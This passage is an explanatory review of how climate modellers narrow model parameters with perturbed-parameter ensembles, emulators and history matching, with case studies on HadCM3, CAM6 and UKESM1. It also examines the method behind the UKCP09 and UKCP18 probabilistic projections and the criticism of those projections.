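Early waves can use a version of the model that takes less computation. Ferster, Mignot and colleagues did this with 12 parameters of the French IPSL model in *Linking Atmosphere‐Only and Coupled Climate Simulations Through Perturbed Parameter Ensembles*. They started with a single column of the atmosphere, which they compared with very detailed simulations of clouds. Forty waves of this ruled out 71.7 per cent of the parameter space. The first wave with the global atmosphere raised the total to 97.9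 per cent, and later waves raised it only to 98.8 per cent. They then ran the version with a full ocean, which takes more computation, at 120 of the surviving settings.

### How history matching differs from calibration

Calibration always produces a posterior distribution, because it rescales the weights of the settings so that they add up to one. Even when every setting misses an observation by 5 standard deviations or more, calibration gives the most weight to the settings that fit least badly, while history matching rules them all out. Ruling out every setting is useful because it means that the model's structural error is larger than the modellers allowed for, or that they misjudged the error in the observations or the emulator.

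Modellers also have to check that they searched thoroughly enough. Yang and colleagues give the example of five parameters that observations each restrict to 5 per cent of their range. The acceptable region is then 0.05⁵ of the parameter space, or about three ten-millionths. A million random settings would probably all miss it, even if the model had no structural error.

History matching doesn't need a prior. It keeps or rules out each setting based on the model's output at that setting, so the result is the same whether the modeller describes falling ice by its speed or by its residence time in the cloud. But the percentage of parameter space removed depends on such choices, because it measures volume on the scales and ranges the modeller picked.

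These percentages can also seem more impressive than they are when there are many parameters. If each of 27 parameters loses 17 per cent of its range, less than 1 per cent of the original volume is left.

The main drawback of history matching is that it doesn't assign probabilities to the surviving settings. A planner who wants to know the probability of more than 4 °C of warming still needs a calibration, which statisticians can carry out within the remaining parameter space.

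### Matching HadCM3 to four observations

Williamson, Goldstein and colleagues (2013), in *History matching for exploring and reducing climate model parameter space*, applied the method to HadCM3, which joins the atmosphere of HadSM3 to a full ocean with currents. Yamazaki, Rowlands and colleagues (2013) note in *Obtaining diverse behaviors in a climate model* that early perturbed-parameter ensembles had a simple ocean or artificial adjustments to the heat flow. The HadCM3 ensemble had neither. The team chose 10,000 combinations of 27 parameters and sent them to the volunteers of climateprediction.net in April 2011. Three years later, more than 3,500 runs had each completed 120 simulated years.

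They used only four observed quantities:

- the global average air temperature at the surface
- the temperature contrast between low and high northern latitudes
- the difference between northern summer and winter temperatures
- the global average rainfall

The four observations ruled out 56 per cent of the parameter space. Global temperature accounted for almost all of this, and the other three excluded little more. The team also tried wider ranges for several parameters, and none of the observations could exclude any part of the extensions. The model therefore didn't become unrealistic at the experts' limits, which supports the 2005 warning by Stainforth and colleagues against treating those limits as firm.

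Removing unrealistic settings also changed the forecast. When carbon dioxide rose by 1 or 2 per cent a year, the Atlantic overturning circulation weakened more, on average, in the remaining part of the parameter space than in the whole space.

### Telling a fixable bias from a structural one

Oceanographers at a workshop in Durham listed several faults of HadCM3 that they considered structural. According to slides by Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2013), *Towards quantifying structural uncertainties in climate models*, these included an Antarctic Circumpolar Current that was too strong, a misplaced gyre in the North Atlantic, and a Gulf Stream that left the American coast in the wrong place. The 2014 study tested whether the error in the Antarctic Circumpolar Current was really structural or whether different parameter values could correct it.

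The Antarctic Circumpolar Current flows around Antarctica, and oceanographers measure it in Drake Passage, south of South America. They had observed a flow of 134 ± 15 Sv. Models in an earlier round of CMIP gave values from −6 to 336 Sv, and only two agreed with the observations.

Williamson and colleagues treated the 15 Sv as three standard deviations and set the discrepancy to zero. A zero discrepancy would make a forecast overconfident, but they wanted to test whether HadCM3 could reproduce the observed current at all, and assuming no discrepancy made that test stricter. The new requirement removed 90.4 per cent of the remaining space, leaving 4.3 per cent of the original. The standard version of HadCM3 was among the settings rejected, but several existing runs met all five requirements.

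The team compared one of these runs with the standard version. The run had a realistic current, and many other features that nobody had selected for were also realistic. The North Atlantic gyre was closer to its correct position, ocean salinity was more accurate almost everywhere outside the Arctic, and rainfall and winds had improved over much of the globe. But parts of the North Pacific were now more than 5 °C too cold, and the subtropical Atlantic had also become colder.

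They therefore added a sixth requirement, on the surface temperature of the subtropical Atlantic, with a tolerance of 2.5 °C, taken as three standard deviations. Only 0.7 per cent of the parameter space passed. This figure comes from a million emulator predictions, because the project had no computing time left for another wave. It is still uncertain whether HadCM3 can have a realistic current without a cold North Pacific, although the team thought the results promising.

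The Gulf Stream fault, by contrast, appears to be structural. Both versions of the model had the same salty patch where the current leaves the coast, and Williamson and colleagues attributed it to the coarse grid, which no parameter can change.

They define a structural error as a bias that changing the parameters can't remove without causing more serious biases, so the diagnosis depends on which biases modellers consider more serious. Modellers who first require a realistic global temperature, and then find no setting that also gives a realistic Atlantic circulation, will call the circulation the structural error. If they had required a realistic circulation first, they might have blamed the temperature. Williamson and colleagues recommend introducing observations in order of importance, so that this judgement is at least explicit.

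The study also shows why modellers can mistake a fixable bias for a structural one during ordinary tuning. They often adjust only one or two parameters of a single process. In HadCM3, two cloud parameters had to change together. With either of them held near its standard value, the team found no acceptable setting, even when all 26 other parameters were free to vary. Acceptable settings also required particular combinations of cloud and ocean parameters, which a group tuning only the atmosphere would miss.

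Low entrainment was the one exception to this flexibility, because no combination of the other 26 parameters could compensate for it. The evidence against the hottest versions of HadSM3 had left open whether low entrainment might be acceptable in some combination, but in HadCM3 it appears not to be. This conclusion also depends on emulators, which are least reliable at the extremes of the parameter ranges. A space with 27 parameters has over 134 million corners, and a few thousand runs can come close to very few of them.

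### When observations conflict

Adding observations should further narrow the range of plausible parameter settings, but in a model with structural errors, different observations can favour incompatible settings. *Detection of potential structural deficiencies in a global aerosol model* (Prévost, Regayre and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In 2020, Johnson and colleagues compared a model with over 9,000 aerosol measurements. The comparison removed only 6 per cent of the uncertainty about how aerosols affect the Earth's energy balance through clouds, partly because some measurements favoured high parameter values and others low ones. In 2023, Regayre and colleagues could use only 13 of 450 measurements before conflicts began to weaken the result.

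Researchers disagree about what to do next. One option is to tolerate some mismatch and look for settings that do reasonably well on everything. Elsaesser and colleagues did this for NASA's ModelE3, using Bayesian calibration with their neural-network emulator. They kept an ensemble of calibrated versions, each required to be close to energy balance and to agree broadly with many satellite observations. These versions simulated shallow clouds and Amazon rainfall better without making the simulated radiation worse, which neither the standard settings nor a Latin hypercube search had achieved.

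They also allowed for errors in the satellite products, and found that these errors strongly affected the estimates of important parameters, including entrainment and the fall speed of cloud ice. A conflict between two observations can therefore come from errors in the satellite products rather than in the model. Many parameters that had seemed unimportant in the first ensemble turned out to be necessary for finding good settings.

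Prévost and colleagues use the conflicts to find what is wrong with the model. They used 221 runs of a British model, UKESM1, with 37 parameters, to emulate a million versions. They compared these with measurements over Europe in January 2017 of sulfate particles, the sulfur dioxide gas from which they form, the total number of particles, and how much light the aerosols block. No version could match the sulfate measurements in different regions at once, and a compromise between the regions worsened the fit to most other variables. Matching the sulfate measurements also conflicted with matching the measurements of blocked light.

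The settings that each observation favours hint at the cause. For example, if matching northern sulfate observations requires fast removal by rain and matching southern ones requires slow removal, the rain scheme is an obvious place to look. A follow-up, *Targeted model developments to improve consistency of observational constraints* (Prévost, Regayre and colleagues, 2026), proposes changing the suspected part of the model, repeating the comparison, and continuing until more observations can be used together. This is the only one of the three approaches that would reduce the structural error. However, the published test covers one winter month on one continent, and a suspected cause isn't confirmed until someone rewrites the code and the conflict goes away. The method also doesn't provide a set of parameters for anyone who needs a forecast now.

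To get usable parameters, Yang and colleagues exclude the observations that conflict. They argue that tolerating a mismatch can bias the parameters. Suppose, for example, that a parameter x can lie between 0 and 1. The model's rainfall is 4x and the observed rainfall is 2, so x = 0.5 fits perfectly. The model's cloud cover is x, but the observed value is 3 (in arbitrary units), which no setting can reach. The rainfall comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the modeller uses a cut-off of 2.

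| Standard deviation allowed for cloud | Accepted for cloud | Accepted for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | nothing | nothing |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

In the middle row, the modeller has widened the tolerance just enough to find some acceptable settings. These settings exclude 0.5, the best value for rainfall, and improve the cloud cover only slightly. In the last row, the tolerance is wide enough that the cloud observation no longer rules out any settings, and the bias disappears. Leaving out the cloud observation gives the same result.

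### Excluding the conflicting observations

Yang and colleagues tested their method on a version of CAM6, the American atmosphere model, that uses a neural network to simulate rain formation. They had 100 runs with 34 parameters. That was too few runs for an elaborate emulator, so they gave each output its own Gaussian process based on the two parameters that affected it most. The outputs were averages over bands of latitude, such as the rainfall between 40° and 50° north, because errors in different regions can cancel out in a global average.

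The method groups outputs that depend on the same two parameters and searches for settings that match all the observations in a group. If there are none, it removes the observation involved in the most conflicts and tries again. It then combines the groups and, if no setting remains, searches again with about a hundred times as many candidates before treating the conflict as structural. The cut-off is 2, with no allowance for discrepancy.

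As a check, the team treated one of the model's own runs as the observations and tried to recover its parameters. In ten such trials, the true values always lay within the estimated ranges. This is reassuring, especially with such a strict cut-off, but a model has no structural error relative to its own runs, so the trials didn't test whether the method achieves its main purpose.

With real observations, the first round reduced the parameter space to 0.29 per cent of its original size. This is equivalent to trimming each of the 34 ranges by 16 per cent, although in practice some shrank greatly and others hardly at all. The team ran the model at 90 of the surviving settings, of which 87 worked, and used the results for a second round. The best version from that round had smaller regional errors than the same model at its standard settings on all six quantities used for matching:

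| Typical regional error | Standard settings | Best version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of clouds on sunlight (W/m²) | 9.58 | 8.05 |
| Effect of clouds on escaping heat (W/m²) | 4.50 | 4.43 |
| Sunlight absorbed (W/m²) | 9.15 | 8.65 |
| Heat escaping to space (W/m²) | 6.53 | 5.94 |
| Water vapour (kg/m²) | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Rainfall (mm/day) | 1.051 | 0.938 |

The improvements are consistent but mostly modest. Yang and colleagues had also left out total cloud cover and the amount of liquid water in clouds from the start, because CAM6 is known to simulate them badly. The error in cloud cover was larger in the best version (15.6 percentage points) than at the standard settings (12.8).

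Another experiment shows more clearly that excluding a quantity from the comparison can increase the model's error in that quantity. None of the original 100 runs matched both the global average of the heat escaping to space and the effect of clouds on it. When the team ignored the cloud effect, the two best versions had almost no error in the average escaping heat, but their error in the cloud effect grew to about 5 watts per square metre, compared with 0.8 at the standard settings.

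To test the effect of wider tolerances, the team raised the cut-off from 2 to 2.5. Fewer observations then ruled out any parameter settings. However, rainfall between 45° and 50° south, which the stricter version had excluded, now restricted the size at which cloud ice turns into snow to a narrow and apparently wrong range. This made the simulated effect of clouds on escaping heat less accurate around 50° north.

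This is a real instance of the middle row in the rainfall example, but it is limited evidence against tolerating structural error. The team had also relaxed a separate rule for discarding suspicious observations in advance, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off. They applied the wider tolerance equally to every output, whereas a careful Bayesian analysis would allow a large discrepancy only for outputs that the model simulates badly. Yang and colleagues say that the result may not carry over to other methods.

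They also acknowledge that emulator uncertainty can hide a structural error, that an output may depend on more than two parameters, and that the order in which the method combines the groups can affect the answer. They assumed that the observations were perfect, which is hard to defend outside a demonstration given the findings of Elsaesser and colleagues about satellite errors.

In the Bayesian method, excluding an observation amounts to giving it an infinite discrepancy variance. Yang and colleagues set that variance to zero for every observation they keep. A separate, finite variance for each output would use more of the evidence, but exclusion is a reasonable shortcut when nobody can estimate those variances reliably. The structural error remains, however, and a forecaster who uses the resulting parameters has to allow for it, particularly if the excluded quantity affects future warming,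 as the heat escaping to space does.

### Equifinality

Different parameter settings can fit the observations equally well, which is called equifinality, and still predict different futures. Even observations that agree with one another may therefore leave the forecast almost as uncertain as before.

Versions of MIROC3 have climate sensitivities ranging from 4 to 10 °C, which shows how different those futures can be. However, Carslaw and colleagues say only that this range is consistent with the model's formulation. They do not claim that every version fits the observations equally well.

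A 2016 aerosol study by Lee and colleagues is more troubling because it suggests that better measurements may not help. Carslaw and colleagues report that, in this study, even nearly error-free aerosol observations hardly reduced the uncertainty about how much aerosols affect the Earth's energy balance, although the observed quantities and this effect depended on some of the same parameters.

Suppose, for example, that the amount of aerosol in the air is the sum of ten independent contributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the effect on the climate depends on only one of them. A perfect measurement of the total would reduce that contribution's standard deviation only to 0.95, because the other nine can compensate for almost any value it takes. Measuring the contribution itself, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, would reduce its standard deviation to 0.45.

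For this reason, Carslaw and colleagues want observations that constrain individual processes, such as how fast rain removes particles, as well as the state that the processes produce together. They also suggest using ensembles to work out in advance which new measurements would reduce the uncertainty most.

Equifinality also means that the share of parameter space a study rules out can be a poor guide to how much it has narrowed the forecasts. History matching may discard 99 per cent of the settings while the remaining 1 per cent still gives nearly the full range of forecasts. That isn't a fault of the method, because tuning to a single version would only conceal the disagreement. But researchers have to compare the forecasts before and after ruling out settings to see how much the observations have reduced the uncertainty.

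### Putting these ensembles into model intercomparisons

Carslaw and colleagues argue that pooling one tuned version of each model makes projections look more certain than modellers know them to be, and that modelling centres should submit several versions. They expect the problem to recur in CMIP7, the next round of the intercomparison. Perturbed-parameter runs of the new British model suggest that the changes which improved its radiation also tend to strengthen its feedbacks, and the previous version already warmed by more than the IPCC's likely range. If the centre submits only one version, users won't see the alternative versions.

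Their eleven recommendations cover six areas:

- Modellers should use ensembles to detect structural errors, and do so while they are developing a model, not after they have tuned it.
- Centres should submit selected versions to intercomparisons, and run several starting states to separate chance from the effect of parameters.
- The field should agree on a common set of observations with stated errors, in a form suitable for automatic comparison with millions of emulated versions.
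- Researchers should study what causes equifinality, and submit versions that fit equally well but predict different futures.
- Ensembles should guide the choice of new observations and help to identify cause and effect.
- Modellers should run ensembles of detailed small-scale models too, and use them to develop better parameterisations.

Intercomparisons could start with a few versions of each model, chosen to span its range of behaviour. Elsaesser and colleagues have already contributed two very different calibrated settings of ModelE3 to CMIP6. With full ensembles from many models, statisticians could emulate each model and history match them all against the same observations. They could then compare the predictions of different model structures after ruling out the parameter settings of each that fit the data poorly, which is impossible with one run per model.

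The main obstacle is computing time, which modelling centres also want to use for finer grids and more processes. Their case is strong, because finer grids simulate storms and local extremes better, and a model that leaves out an important process will be wrong at every parameter setting. On this view, a large ensemble can make only minor improvements to a deficient model. Carslaw and colleagues reply that decades of added detail have made models look more like the real climate without narrowing the spread in climate sensitivity or in the effect of aerosols. Each new process adds its own parameters, and even models with grid boxes about a kilometre wide need some parameterisations.

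HadCM3's unrealistic Antarctic current had looked like a reason to build a better model, but existing runs with different parameters already produced a realistic current. In their 2013 slides, Williamson and colleagues even claimed that repeated history matching would "dramatically improve" current models without finer grids or better physics. But HadCM3's Gulf Stream fault probably does need a finer grid. A centre that checks its parameters first can find out which faults justify building a better model.

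An emulator can also make the choice less stark by combining many runs of a coarse model with a few runs of a fine one. The coarse runs show roughly how the output responds to the parameters, and the fine runs correct that estimate. Williamson and colleagues had earlier used this approach to emulate 200 years of the Atlantic overturning in HadCM3 from 16 HadCM3 runs and a large ensemble of FAMOUS, a faster version of the same model. The method works less well when a finer grid requires different parameterisations, because the coarse runs then provide little information about the new parameters.

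## A national forecast built this way: the UK Climate Projections

In 2009 the British government published UKCP09, its first climate projections with probabilities. The previous set, from 2002, gave a single projection for each emission scenario. For UKCP09, the Met Office Hadley Centre combined a perturbed-parameter ensemble, an emulator, observations and a discrepancy, following the Bayesian method of Goldstein and Rougier. James Murphy, who had led the 2004 experiment with HadSM3, also led this project. *A methodology for probabilistic predictions of regional climate change from perturbed physics* (Murphy, Booth and colleagues, 2007) had described an earlier version of the method.

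### What planners received

UKCP09 divides the country into squares 25 km wide and also gives results for 16 regions and 23 river basins. For each area, it projects quantities ranging from average temperature to rainfall on the wettest day of winter, under three emission scenarios and for seven overlapping 30-year periods (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009, *UK Climate Projections science report*). Each result is a change from the climate of 1961–1990.

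Frigg and colleagues use summer rainfall in central London as an example. Under the medium emission scenario, the central estimate is a fall of between 20 and 30 per cent. The central estimate is the median, so the method gives equal probability to a fall larger than the median and a smaller one. Readers can easily mistake the estimate for a 50 per cent chance that the fall will be between 20 and 30 per cent.

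A planner has to look up other probability levels to see the range. The largest projected drying is in parts of the far south of England, where the central estimate for the 2080s is about 40 per cent less summer rain. The 10 per cent level there is a fall of 65 per cent, which means the method gives a one in ten chance of a larger fall. The 90 per cent level is a fall of 6 per cent, which leaves a one in ten chance of a smaller fall or an increase.

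### From 31 parameters to a weighted ensemble

As in the 2004 experiment, experts chose the parameters, this time 31 of them, and gave each a plausible range. The team then gave every continuous parameter a trapezoidal prior, which is flat over the middle 75 per cent of the range and falls linearly to zero at either end. For the entrainment coefficient, with the 2004 range of 0.6 to 9, this prior gives a 9 per cent chance of a value below 1.8. A flat prior would give 14 per cent, and the triangular prior that Rougier had thought easier to defend would give 7 per cent.

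The ensemble of 280 HadSM3 versions grew in three stages. The first 53 came from the 2004 experiment, which changed one parameter at a time. Another 128 changed many parameters together, in combinations chosen to cover a wide range of climate sensitivities while simulating the present climate well. The last 99 filled in regions of parameter space where parameters interact strongly.

The emulator had to predict 12 climate quantities, including sea-surface temperature, rainfall, cloud cover and humidity. A single map of one quantity has about 7,000 values, so the team reduced the maps to six global patterns, which capture 66 per cent of the variance across the ensemble. Six numbers, one for each pattern, summarise a version's present climate. Statistical tests indicated that adding more patterns would mostly add noise.

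The team emulated a million parameter settings and weighted each by its agreement with observations. The comparison used the six numbers for present climate, plus four measures of how temperature changed during the twentieth century:

- the global average
- the contrast between land and ocean
- the contrast between the two hemispheres
- the gradient from south to north in the northern mid-latitudes

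Murphy and colleagues gave each version of the model a single weight for all purposes. A version that simulates British rainfall well but the tropics badly therefore gets a low weight even for forecasts of British rainfall, because they suspected that such local successes often come from errors that cancel. Distant processes also affect British weather, so a version's local record alone is a poor guide to the quality of its forecast.

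### Treating other models as the real world

The team couldn't measure the discrepancy for the future, so they measured how far HadSM3 was from 12 other climate models. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take one of the other models and treat its output as if it were the real climate.
2. Use the emulator to find the HadSM3 setting that comes closest to it, judged by the six numbers for present climate and six more for the response to doubled carbon dioxide.
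3. Record the remaining difference for every quantity in the forecast.
4. Repeat the search from four random starting points, and do the same for all 12 models.

This produced 48 differences for each quantity. Their average became the mean of the discrepancy, which shifts the forecast, and their scatter became its variance, which widens the forecast.

Suppose Wales warms by 2.0, 3.0 and 2.5 °C in three other models, and by 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1 °C in the HadSM3 versions closest to them. The differences are −0.4, +0.1 and −0.6 °C. The forecaster would lower every HadSM3 result by the average difference, 0.3 °C, and add an uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.36 °C.

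Step 2 is demanding because it requires a match on global patterns. If the team had matched only British temperatures, they would nearly always have found a HadSM3 version that agreed, and the discrepancy would have been misleadingly small.

The average shift in British monthly temperatures was usually less than 0.5 °C either way. The largest shift was for Scotland in March. HadSM3 is too cold there, so it has too much snow. When carbon dioxide doubles, the extra snow melts and uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and exaggerates the warming. The other models don't have this fault to the same degree, so the discrepancy lowered the forecast. Together with the other adjustments, it lowered the forecast so far that the method gave a 15 per cent chance of less warming than in any run of any model. Murphy and colleagues considered the direction of the shift realistic but its size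 "a cause for concern", and said that if most cases had looked like this one, they could hardly have justified publishing temperature probabilities.

The UK Climate Projections left out some results, including those for the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface. For that quantity, two of the other models often lay at or beyond the edge of the HadSM3 ensemble. This made the discrepancy so wide that it gave substantial probability to decreases that no model had simulated. The projections also left out soil moisture, because models define it differently.

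### From doubled carbon dioxide to a 25 km square

HadSM3 gives the climate long after carbon dioxide has doubled, but planners want the climate of the 2050s. To convert one into the other, the team scaled each version's local change by the global warming at the time:

local change at time t = T(t) × (local change in HadSM3 / S) + correction + error.

Here S is the version's climate sensitivity and T(t) is the global warming by time t, which a very simple climate model calculates. If a version has a sensitivity of 4 °C and warms London by 5 °C, then 2.4 °C of global warming implies 3.0 °C of warming in London before the correction.

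Murphy and colleagues estimated the correction and the error from 17 runs of HadCM3, the version with a full ocean, covering 1860 to 2100. They predicted each run from its HadSM3 counterpart and recorded the size of each miss. Scaling fails where the local change isn't proportional to global warming. In northern Australia, for example, rainfall in the model first increases and later decreases. They found no strong effect of this kind over Britain. Even so, scaling contributed substantially to the final uncertainty, and they expected much narrower distributions once they had the computing power to use the full ocean throughout.

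The simple model also made it possible to include processes that the 280 HadSM3 versions left out. Three more ensembles of HadCM3 varied parameters for the ocean, sulphate particles and the carbon that plants and soils take up. The ocean parameters had little effect on global warming. The carbon parameters mattered about as much as the atmospheric ones. With identical emissions, varying the carbon parameters produced carbon dioxide concentrations in 2100 of 669 to 1,130 parts per million. Many other probabilistic forecasts of the time left out this uncertainty.

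The last step was to add local detail. HadSM3's grid boxes are about 300 km wide, and five of them cover the UK's land. The team ran a regional model with 25 km boxes 17 times, each time taking the weather at its edges from one of the HadCM3 runs. Six of the regional runs had too many dry days and too little variation in the weather, which the team traced to one badly translated parameter, so they used the other 11. For each 25 km box, they fitted a straight line through the origin relating the change in the regional model to the change in a nearby global box. The slope for winter rainfall is above 1 on many coasts, where the regional model shows a larger change than the global model, and well below 1 over parts of Wales and northern Scotland.

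This step assumes that the slope is the same for every parameter setting and every period, and it relies on regional models from one institution. The results for 25 km squares also look more precise than they are. A regional model can add the effect of a hill or a coastline, but if the global model simulates too few storms reaching Britain, the regional model will have too few as well. Murphy and colleagues expressed moderate confidence in changes at the scale of a continent and told users that the 25 km results were only "indicative".

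The final product for each place was 10,000 equally likely samples. A water company can use them to estimate the chance of a summer that is both hot and dry, which it couldn't get from separate probabilities for temperature and rainfall. In *Probabilistic projections for 21st century European climate*, Harris, Collins and colleagues (2010) calculated such joint probabilities for the rest of Europe.

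### How much the choices affected the answer

Nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2080s, so the team tested whether reasonable changes to the method would have altered it. In an annex to UK Climate Projections' *Projections from the ensemble of regional climate models*, David Sexton and Murphy repeated the calculation with six changes, one at a time. They doubled the variance of the future discrepancy, halved it, and left out two coarse models when estimating it. They made the priors flat, then flat over ranges 15 per cent wider. They also used five climate patterns in the weighting instead of six.

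The table gives their results for the global grid box that covers Wales, for 2070–2099 under the medium scenario. The brackets show the lowest and highest values from the six tests.

| Change | 10% level | 50% level | 90% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer temperature (°C) | 2.4 (2.1 to 2.7) | 4.2 (4.1 to 4.6) | 6.3 (6.1 to 6.8) |
| Winter temperature (°C) | 1.8 (1.7 to 1.9) | 2.9 (2.9 to 3.0) | 4.2 (4.2 to 4.3) |
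| Summer rainfall (%) | −51 (−55 to −48) | −28 (−32 to −27) | 0 (−3 to +4) |
| Winter rainfall (%) | +8 (+6 to +13) | +24 (+24 to +31) | +47 (+45 to +54) |

The six changes moved no temperature by more than 0.5 °C and no rainfall figure by more than about 7 percentage points. These shifts are small compared with the distance between the 10 and 90 per cent levels. The same changes had much larger effects before the team applied the observations, especially on rainfall, so the observations had removed much of the dependence on the priors.

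Frigg and colleagues reply that these tests change the priors only slightly. Their concern is the problem of scale, in which a flat prior for a parameter conflicts with a flat prior for its inverse. For the entrainment coefficient, switching from one to the other would be a much larger change. The chance of a value below 1.8 is about 19 per cent under the widest flat prior that Sexton and Murphy tried, and 71 per cent under a prior that is flat in the inverse of the coefficient. Nobody knows what the projections would have looked like with such a prior, but few modellers would defend one that puts most of its weight near the value that fills HadSM3's stratosphere with water. The team described its own prior as one of several equally defensible choices.

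Sexton and Murphy also compared UKCP09 with the method that scales a forecast to match past warming. The two methods gave similar medians and ranges for the annual temperature of northern Europe. This agreement is weaker evidence because they applied the scaling method to the same 17 runs of HadCM3. They also left out the carbon cycle and the local detail to make the comparison fair, so it doesn't test the projections of rainfall in a 25 km square.

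None of these tests could detect an error common to all climate models. Sexton and Murphy acknowledged this and called the absence of such an error an "untestable assumption". A shared error could easily have a larger effect than anything in the table. If every model underestimated summer warming in Wales by 1 °C, the chance of exceeding 6.3 °C would be about 25 per cent instead of 10.

### The case against the projections

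Frigg and colleagues object to using UKCP09's probabilities to make decisions, and focus on two assumptions about structural error. They don't dispute that people are warming the planet or that models help scientists understand how.

The first assumption is that HadSM3 at its best setting is close enough to the real climate for a modest correction to make up the difference. They give several reasons to doubt this. The model's Andes are too low and too smooth, and it omits chains of small volcanic islands that affect the real atmosphere. Models of this generation couldn't reproduce the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s even when researchers supplied the observed sea temperatures. Different models' simulations of the twentieth century differ by as much as 3 °C in the planet's average temperature.

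The projections use changes in temperature, so a constant error cancels out unless it also affects the change. It can do so because snow and ice respond to the actual temperature. In Scotland in March, for example, the model was too cold, and its warming was wrong as a result. The error showed up in the discrepancy because the other models didn't share it.

Frigg and colleagues take their statistical evidence from the 2004 experiment. Murphy's team had compared the 53 versions of the model with observations of 32 climate variables. The average error was between 5 and 8 standard deviations, and for some variables it was over 20. Frigg and colleagues conclude that the observations are extremely unlikely if the model is right. That is true of the model alone, but the discrepancy term is meant to allow for such errors.

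Murphy and colleagues checked whether the discrepancy was large enough for the past. They found the HadSM3 setting that best fitted the observations, and divided each squared error by the value they had expected from the discrepancy, the emulator and the measurements. If their estimates were right, the average ratio should have been about 1. It was about 0.3, so the errors were smaller than they had allowed for. The ratio was low partly because they chose the setting for its fit, from a space with 31 parameters, and such a setting will have smaller errors than a typical one. They also warned that the discrepancy may be too small for the future even if it is too large for the past.

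The second assumption is that other models can stand in for the real world. Frigg and colleagues compare this to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newton's laws. The orbit drifts slightly in a way that only Einstein's theory explains, and comparing one Newtonian model with a dozen others would never reveal the error. Frigg and colleagues mainly worry that all the models may be wrong in the same direction, which would put the whole distribution in the wrong place. Widening the published ranges a little would not correct that. They support this with an argument from nonlinear dynamics about how small errors in a model's equations grow.

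They seem mistaken in another complaint, that UKCP09 leaves out uncertainty about the starting state. The team ran few repeats, but Murphy and colleagues explain that the error terms of both the emulator and the scaling in time include chance variation in the simulated weather. The published probabilities therefore include a rough estimate of this uncertainty.

### How far climate models share errors

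Some simple algebra shows what is at stake in the second assumption. Suppose that every model's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. Subtracting one model from another removes the error they share. The differences between HadSM3 and the other models therefore scatter with a standard deviation of only

√(1 − r),

which UKCP09's procedure would take as the uncertainty from structural error. The procedure also shifts the forecast by the average difference, which moves it to the average of the 12 other models. The actual error of that average has a standard deviation of

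√(r + (1 − r)/12).

| Correlation between models' errors | Uncertainty the procedure gives (°C) | Actual uncertainty (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The procedure is too cautious if the models' errors are nearly independent, and overconfident if their correlation is above about 0.5. The more alike the models are, the more certain the forecast looks. The real calculation is more complicated but has the same two effects.

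Some evidence suggests that the models' errors are partly independent. The average of many models usually matches the present climate better than any single model does, which couldn't happen if all the errors were the same. The ratio of 0.3 also suggests that the procedure was somewhat cautious for the past quantities the team used.

There is also good evidence that the models shared errors. All the models of that generation had coarse grids, and many used similar parameterisations. They tended to produce too few blocking anticyclones over Europe in winter. These areas of high pressure stay in place for days or weeks and divert storms, so they have a large effect on British weather. Frigg and colleagues cite several statistical studies, by Mikyoung Jun, Reto Knutti and others, which found that the errors of different models were not independent.

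The 12 models in the procedure were not very diverse either. The team started with 14 and dropped two because they were too similar to others from the same institutions. The remaining list still included two versions of MIROC3.2, a Japanese model, at different resolutions, and one of the "other" models came from the Hadley Centre itself.

The right value of r depends on what is being forecast. Warming averaged over a large region depends mostly on heat and moisture, which the models represent reasonably well, so the procedure may well be adequate for it. Rainfall in a particular part of England depends on storm tracks and blocking, where the models have known errors in common. UKCP09's figure for London's summer rain is therefore much less reliable than its figure for the warming of northern Europe, although it presents both in the same form.

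The team agreed with much of this. In 2007 they had written that their discrepancy "should be regarded as a lower bound", since it includes only some of the possible structural errors. Murphy and colleagues repeated the point in 2009, adding that poor models among the 12 could instead make the estimate too large. They defined a probability as the degree to which the available evidence supports an outcome, given current understanding and their method, and told users to expect the numbers to change. They still thought the projections suitable for decisions that can't wait. Planners also have to rely on forecasts of population, prices and technology, and the team believed its climate projections were at least as robust.

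Frigg and colleagues answer that a probability is useful for a decision only if someone would be willing to bet on it. A lower bound on the discrepancy doesn't meet that standard. They list seven conditions for trusting such a forecast, including evidence that the models share no known shortcoming. No collection of climate models could satisfy that condition, so a planner who adopted the list would have to do without probabilities.

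The critics have a stronger case about how the project presented its results to users. The summary of the science report describes the change at the 10 per cent level as "very likely to be exceeded", which reads as a statement about the climate, while the conditions attached to it are in the technical chapters. The project also published worked examples that applied the probabilities to overheating in buildings, forestry and flood management. An engineer who followed one of these could easily treat the 90 per cent level for a 25 km square as a safe design limit, although the team believed the real uncertainty was probably larger. It would be more prudent to treat the published range as the minimum a design should cope with, and to check how the design would perform beyond it.

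### The 2018 projections and their revision

The next projections, UKCP18, kept the probabilities and added new sets of detailed model runs. Users can explore these runs as examples of how the future climate might unfold, but they are not meant to provide a probability distribution, according to the Met Office's *UKCP18 Overview report*. The most detailed set has a 2.2 km grid, which represents large summer thunderstorms much better than a 25 km grid can.

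The Met Office's *Headline findings* recommends the probabilistic projections for the broadest range of uncertainty. For detailed studies of impacts, it recommends using the runs with grids of 60, 12 and 2.2 km, which the Met Office calls "plausible", and checking where they lie within the probabilistic range. A city planning its drains can then test them against realistic hour-by-hour simulations of downpours without having to believe a probability for each one. This is close to the storylines that Stainforth recommends, although Stainforth would use them instead of probabilities and the Met Office offers both.

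The probabilities changed again when Harris, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Update to UKCP18 probabilistic projections*, made five improvements to the calculation, which uses 360 model simulations to produce 3,000 possible paths for the future climate. One improvement corrected a bias in how the projected changes were centred on the 1981–2000 baseline.

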